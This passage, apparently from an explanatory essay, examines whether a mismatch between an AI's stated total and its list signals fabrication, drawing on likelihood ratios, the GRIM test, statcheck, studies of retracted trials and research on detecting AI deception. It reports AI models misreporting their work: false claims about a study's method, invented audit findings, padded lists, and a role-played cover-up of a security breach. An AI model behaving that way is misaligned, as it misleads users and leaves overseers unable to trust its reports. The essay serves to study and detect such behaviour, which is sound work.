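The user can also ask the agent for details to look up. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model asserts, from a receipt, which someone else can check against a fixed file. A list of 40 filenames contains only citations. If the agent also gives the exact location of a passage in each file and explains how it supports a finding, the user can check a few of the passages. This tests whether the findings have a basis in the files, but not whether the agent read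 the rest of each file.

Correct answers to some questions don't make an agent's other answers reliable. Sánchez describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, which was helping to prepare his paper, gave accurate tables of results but made three false statements about how the study worked. For instance, it said the study did not include a test that was part of it. A user who checked only the numbers would have found no errors. Sánchez couldn't tell from the tone which statements were false, and found them only by noticing inconsistencies and returning to the source documents. This single case doesn't show how often accurate results and false statements occur together.

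If none of these options is available, the user can still compare the agent's total with its list. A mismatch would justify a further question, but a match would be weak evidence that the agent had done the work, since it could have copied the filenames or invented entries, as Gemini apparently did with its audit findings. For work that matters, it is better to turn on logging before the agent starts, because a list the agent writes afterwards can't replace a log.

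## How much a mismatch should change one's mind

Premise 3 of the argument for the check is that honest causes of a mismatch are rare, or that a user can recognize them. Honest people overreport when they answer in parts, models miscount their own lists, and agents attach real numbers to the wrong results. These causes are too common for a mismatch to prove fabrication. A mismatch can still be evidence of fabrication if it appears more often in fabricated answers than in honest ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often.

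### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of fabricated answers that have a mismatch divided by the share of honest answers that have one. "Honest" here includes answers with honest errors. A ratio of 1 means a mismatch carries no information about whether an answer is fabricated. If the ratio is above 1, finding a mismatch raises the probability that the answer is fabricated, and if it is below 1, finding one lowers it.

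The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model fabricates 100 of 1,000 answers, and its total and list disagree in 60% of the fabricated answers and 30% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. That gives 60 mismatches among the fabricated answers and 270 among the honest ones. A mismatch therefore raises the probability that an answer is fabricated from 10% to 18% (60 of 330).

A match is also weak evidence. The total matches the list in 40 fabricated answers and 630 honest ones, so 6% of the matching answers are fabricated.

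Odds give the same result faster. The odds of fabrication start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio makes them 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

The table changes the two rates but still assumes that the model fabricates 10% of its answers.

| Mismatches in fabricated answers | Mismatches in honest answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fabrication after a mismatch | Chance of fabrication after a match |
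|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |
| 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 5% | 12% |

The check is much more useful in the second row than in the first because false alarms are rarer, even though it catches no more fabrication.

In the third row, a mismatch is evidence of honesty, because a model that pads its lists with invented titles rarely produces one, while an honest model that forgets a few titles often does. A user who trusted the matching answers would be trusting those more likely to be fabricated. Nobody has shown that current models behave this way, but the experiments on padding suggest it is possible.

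The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If the model fabricated half its answers, a mismatch with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability of fabrication to 67%. Fabrication rates vary widely by task. GPT-4, now long out of date, apparently invented almost half of the references that Agrawal and colleagues asked for, while a current model counting the items in a short document may invent almost nothing.

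### Size, direction and subject

A gap of one and a gap of 20 can have different likelihood ratios. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 24% of honest answers have a small gap (one or two) and 6% have a larger one, while 30% of fabricated answers have a small gap and 30% have a larger one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25 for a small gap and 5 for a larger one. If the model fabricates 10% of its answers, a small gap raises the probability of fabrication to only 12%, but a larger one raises it to 36%.

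How suspicious a gap is depends on how often honest answers of the same kind produce a gap of that size. Larger gaps aren't always more suspicious, because some honest errors are large. Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong counts were often exactly 100 too low, and honest guesses about a quantity nobody knows can differ by a large factor.

The direction of a mismatch also matters. Forgetting shortens lists, so honest lists written from memory should fall short of their totals more often than they exceed them. The direction is harder to interpret in an agent's report on its work, because an inflated total and an incomplete list produce the same gap.

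The subject of the question affects both rates:

- For items in a document that the model can still see, honest mismatches should be rare if the model numbers the items, so a mismatch means more. But the user can also count the items in the document, which is better evidence.
- For facts recalled from training, a model may have learned a correct total without learning every title, so honest mismatches are more common.
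- For an agent's work, a fabricating agent can copy filenames from a directory listing, which reduces the number of mismatches that fabrication produces.
- For estimates such as renovation costs, the parts seldom add up exactly to a separately estimated total. If that is true of nearly all honest and fabricated estimates, the ratio is close to 1 and only the size of the gap can help.

### Contradictions in right and wrong answers

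Without a direct test of totals against lists, the nearest data on models come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study of when people trust a chatbot's answers. The researchers chose 12 factual questions that most people get wrong, each with two possible answers. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true, compared with none of the 12 explanations for right answers.

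One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The response defending the wrong answer was yes, followed by population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Brazil's share is therefore just under half, so a reader could find the mistake by dividing one number by the other.

Another response comes close to a total that contradicts its list. It agrees that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, which allows one exception, then names the echidna as a second. The third response ranks skin above the lungs in percentage of water, then gives 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

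Contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right answers. The sample is far too small to support the infinite likelihood ratio these counts give. If 22% of explanations for right answers contained contradictions, a sample of 12 would still have none about 5% of the time. And if contradictions were unrelated to whether an answer was right, three among the 24 responses would all fall among the wrong answers about 11% of the time.

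The wrong answers were also unusual, because the researchers had told the model which answer to defend. In the Brazil case, the model had figures good enough to refute that answer. A model without such figures might invent populations that fit the wrong answer. Even in these favorable conditions, nine of the 12 wrong answers came with no contradiction, so a reader looking for one would have missed them.

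Readers don't always act on a contradiction. In an experiment with 308 people, participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, most participants accepted the wrong answer even though the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge.

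### Impossible averages

Published science provides much larger samples, because researchers have ways to check the numbers in a paper against each other. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced one such method, whose name is short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people each gave a whole-number rating and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A sum of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a sum of 70 gives 3.50. No sum gives 3.47, so the average, the number of people or the description of the ratings must be wrong.

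The test multiplies the average by the number of scores, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and divides by the number of scores again. Here, 3.47 × 20 is 69.4, which rounds to 69, and 69/20 is 3.45 rather than the reported 3.47, so the average fails the test.

The test works best on small groups. With 20 scores, only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so a random wrong average would fail about 80% of the time. With 75 scores, it would fail only 25% of the time. With 100 or more, essentially every average reported to two decimal places passes, so passing is not evidence that the average is correct.

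Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 that they could test. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 had more serious problems, often with inconsistencies in several places. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles whose inconsistencies seemed most important, and received data or enough information to check nine of them. All nine contained real reporting errors.

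The causes Brown and Heathers describe were slips. Some authors misreported the number of participants or overlooked missing answers. One selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula, which mixed the average of one group into the calculations for another. Others copied numbers incorrectly. Brown and Heathers don't attribute any of the nine cases to misconduct, although they thought there was a strong case for retracting one article.

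Those nine may not be typical. For the other 12 articles, the researchers refused, didn't reply, couldn't be reached or never sent what they had offered. A researcher who had invented data would have a good reason not to share it, so those 12 may include the cases the test was most likely to expose.

The GRIM test can also raise false alarms. In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers had misread part of the article, treating a measure as a single rating when it combined several, which makes more averages possible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes the same problem in a public dispute over studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic counted one rating per participant for each smell, but the published scores combined two or three. With the right number of ratings, some of the "impossible" averages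 became possible. The critic had done the arithmetic correctly but counted the wrong thing, as a user might when a model's list includes novellas and its total doesn't.

### A program that checks p-values

A program called statcheck looks for a different inconsistency. Psychology papers often report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it and compares the result with the p-value in the paper.

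The program statcheck allows for rounding. A test statistic printed as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, so the program accepts any p-value in the corresponding range. A user could make the same allowance for a model's rounded totals.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found readable results in 16,695. Of those, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one error that changed whether the result counted as statistically significant.

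But only 9.7% of the individual p-values were inconsistent, and only 1.4% changed a conclusion. The share of articles with an error is much higher because most articles report many results. The same thing happens when a user checks several totals. If each honest total has a 10% chance of disagreeing with its list, and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten honest totals will disagree. One mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty in a long report with many totals than in a short answer with few.

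The errors tended to favor significance. Of the p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should have been nonsignificant, while 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant should have been significant. Significant results are generally easier to publish, so some authors could have rounded in their own favor. Nuijten and colleagues also suggest that authors may check welcome results less carefully, or that journals may publish accidental "significant" results more readily. A similar pattern in an agent's reports would deserve attention, but it would not show intent either.

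Estimates of statcheck's accuracy differ. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) found that it caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies and cleared between 96.0% and 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites a reanalysis in which it caught only 52% of inconsistencies. The difference probably depends on whether errors the program can't read count as misses, because it recognizes only results in a strict format and overlooks most tables. In an earlier comparison, it read 67.5% of the results people had found by hand.

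That comparison also shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on definitions. Researchers checking by hand judged 4.3% of p-values inconsistent, and statcheck flagged 7.2%. Half of the difference arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, while the researchers accepted it as a rounded number. Most of the rest came from p-values that had been legitimately adjusted for multiple tests, an adjustment statcheck doesn't take into account.

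### From an inconsistency to misconduct

An impossible average or p-value shows that something is wrong with a paper, but not why. *Tools of the data detective* concludes that inconsistent averages probably come from carelessness and only rarely from dishonesty. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can tell honest error from fraud. Neither the GRIM study nor the statcheck study measured how often inconsistencies resulted from misconduct.

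One study of medical trials comes closer to giving a real likelihood ratio. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 retracted reports with 50 unretracted ones from the same journals. Three scientists who didn't know which reports were which looked for contradictions, and a fourth had to agree with each one they found. In one report, for example, the three treatment groups had five, five and six patients, but the stated total was 15.

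The scientists found at least one contradiction in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the unretracted ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. They found three or more in 70% of the retracted reports and 34% of the unretracted ones, a ratio of about 2.1. Both ratios are close to the 2 in the first invented example.

These ratios are for retraction, though, not fabrication. Journals had retracted only 23 of the 50 reports for misconduct. The rest involved honest errors, plagiarism, duplicate publication or unclear reasons. Contradictions appeared in 19 of the 23 misconduct cases (83%) and 23 of the other 27 (85%). In this small sample, contradictions helped to identify unreliable reports but did not distinguish misconduct from other reasons for retraction.

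By design, half the reports in the sample had been retracted, so the study can't show how likely a report with a contradiction is to be false. That depends on how common false reports are in the first place, which is very uncertain. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct, and an assessment of individual patient data that found false data in 44% of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. If the ratio of 1.75 applied to false data, a contradiction would raise the probability from 2% to about 3%, or from 44% to about 58%.

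Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, tested the GRIM test and a related test of standard deviations as fraud detectors by comparing retracted psychology articles with legitimate ones. Neither test did better than chance. Looking for unusually large effects, which compares a study with other research instead of checking whether its own numbers agree, worked much better. The result suggests that an arithmetic check can be good at finding errors and still be useless for identifying fraud.

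None of these ratios applies directly to language models that invent titles, because such models differ too much from people who misreport results. The studies do show that we need to estimate separately how often inconsistencies come from fabrication, because a check's accuracy at finding them is weak evidence of what caused them.

### Why honest and deceptive answers are hard to label

To measure a likelihood ratio, researchers need answers that they already know to be honest or fabricated. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such labels are hard to get for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some end.

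A false answer may be a trained reflex rather than a strategy to deceive. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, it may have learned only to respond to the name, without any goal about what Alice believes. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the answers change as a strategy would require.

The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, in a reply written like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the situation as real.

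A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They suggest its answers may be better described as honest statements of a changed belief than as lies.

Researchers can settle some cases by reading the model's written reasoning, which may include a stated intention to deceive. But if they label all the remaining answers honest, they will mislabel any deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

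Fabrication is easier to label than deception, because researchers only need to know whether the model had knowledge or a record to support its answer. Careless instructions could still spoil a test. If the prompt states that a novelist wrote 12 novels, the model has a source for that number, so repeating it isn't fabrication, even if the number is false. If the prompt tells the model to make up a bibliography, the result is fiction, which may differ from what the model invents when nobody asks it to.

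Studies of scientific fraud face the same difficulty. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) got around the lack of reliable labels by asking researchers to fabricate results for experiments that other teams had carried out. In the first of two studies, it compared 39 fabricated sets of results with 36 that were probably genuine. Some methods, such as looking for unusually large effects, separated them fairly well. In the second study, a method that examined the digits in raw data did no better than chance. However, people who fabricate data on request may not do it the way real fraudsters do.

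### What a fair test would require

To test the total-against-list check fairly, researchers could write texts about fictional novelists, whose true lists of books they would control, and train an open-weight model on them. For some novelists, the texts would give both the total and every title. For others, they would give only the total, only the titles or only some of the titles. They would leave out a final group entirely. Researchers could then label each answer by what the model had a chance to learn, without guessing why the model gave it.

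Training on a text doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it, so the researchers should also ask about each title individually. They should label each title separately from the total, because a model that learned nine titles and lists twelve may have given nine honest answers and three fabricated ones.

The check can mislead when a model knows how many novels a novelist published but can name few or none of them. A model that gives the right total and lists only the titles it knows will fail the check despite being honest, while one that invents the rest will pass. Leaving out such novelists would make the check look more reliable than it is.

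Proprietary models need a different setup, because outsiders can't control their training. Researchers could create the honest condition by putting a complete list in the prompt, and the other condition by asking about people who don't exist. Many models will answer that they don't know the person. Researchers should report those replies separately, because counting them as matches or mismatches would distort both rates. For agents, researchers can use logs to check which files the agent opened, provided the agent can't edit the logs.

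The honest and fabricated conditions should use lists of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise the check might appear to detect fabrication when it only detects long lists. The honest condition should also include the ordinary complications that cause false alarms, such as novellas, alternative titles and totals that a model is likely to round.

The researchers should ask for the total and the list in separate sessions, so that neither answer can influence the other, and ask for each several times to show random variation. They should also repeat the test with both questions in one conversation, in both orders, because most people would use the check that way. The difference between the two versions would show how much models adjust one answer to fit the other.

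Software should count the items in each list after merging duplicates under rules set in advance. If people have to decide whether two titles refer to the same book, they shouldn't know which condition an answer came from, just as the scientists in Cole and colleagues' study didn't know which reports had been retracted.

The results should include the share of fabricated answers that contain a mismatch (the hit rate) and the share of honest answers that do (the false-alarm rate), with the uncertainty in each. Separate figures for each model, subject, and size and direction of gap would let users find the ratio of the two rates closest to their own situation. The study also needs many honest answers. If 5% of 400 independent honest answers contain a mismatch, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. With only 12 answers, a false-alarm rate of 5% would be hard to distinguish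 from one of 20%.

Researchers could also use the same answers to test other methods, such as repeating the question or asking who wrote each title. Comparing a total with a list takes only two requests, so the check might be worth using even if it is less accurate than ten repeated samples. But if comparing two lists exposes more invented titles, users would do better to ask for a second list instead of a total.
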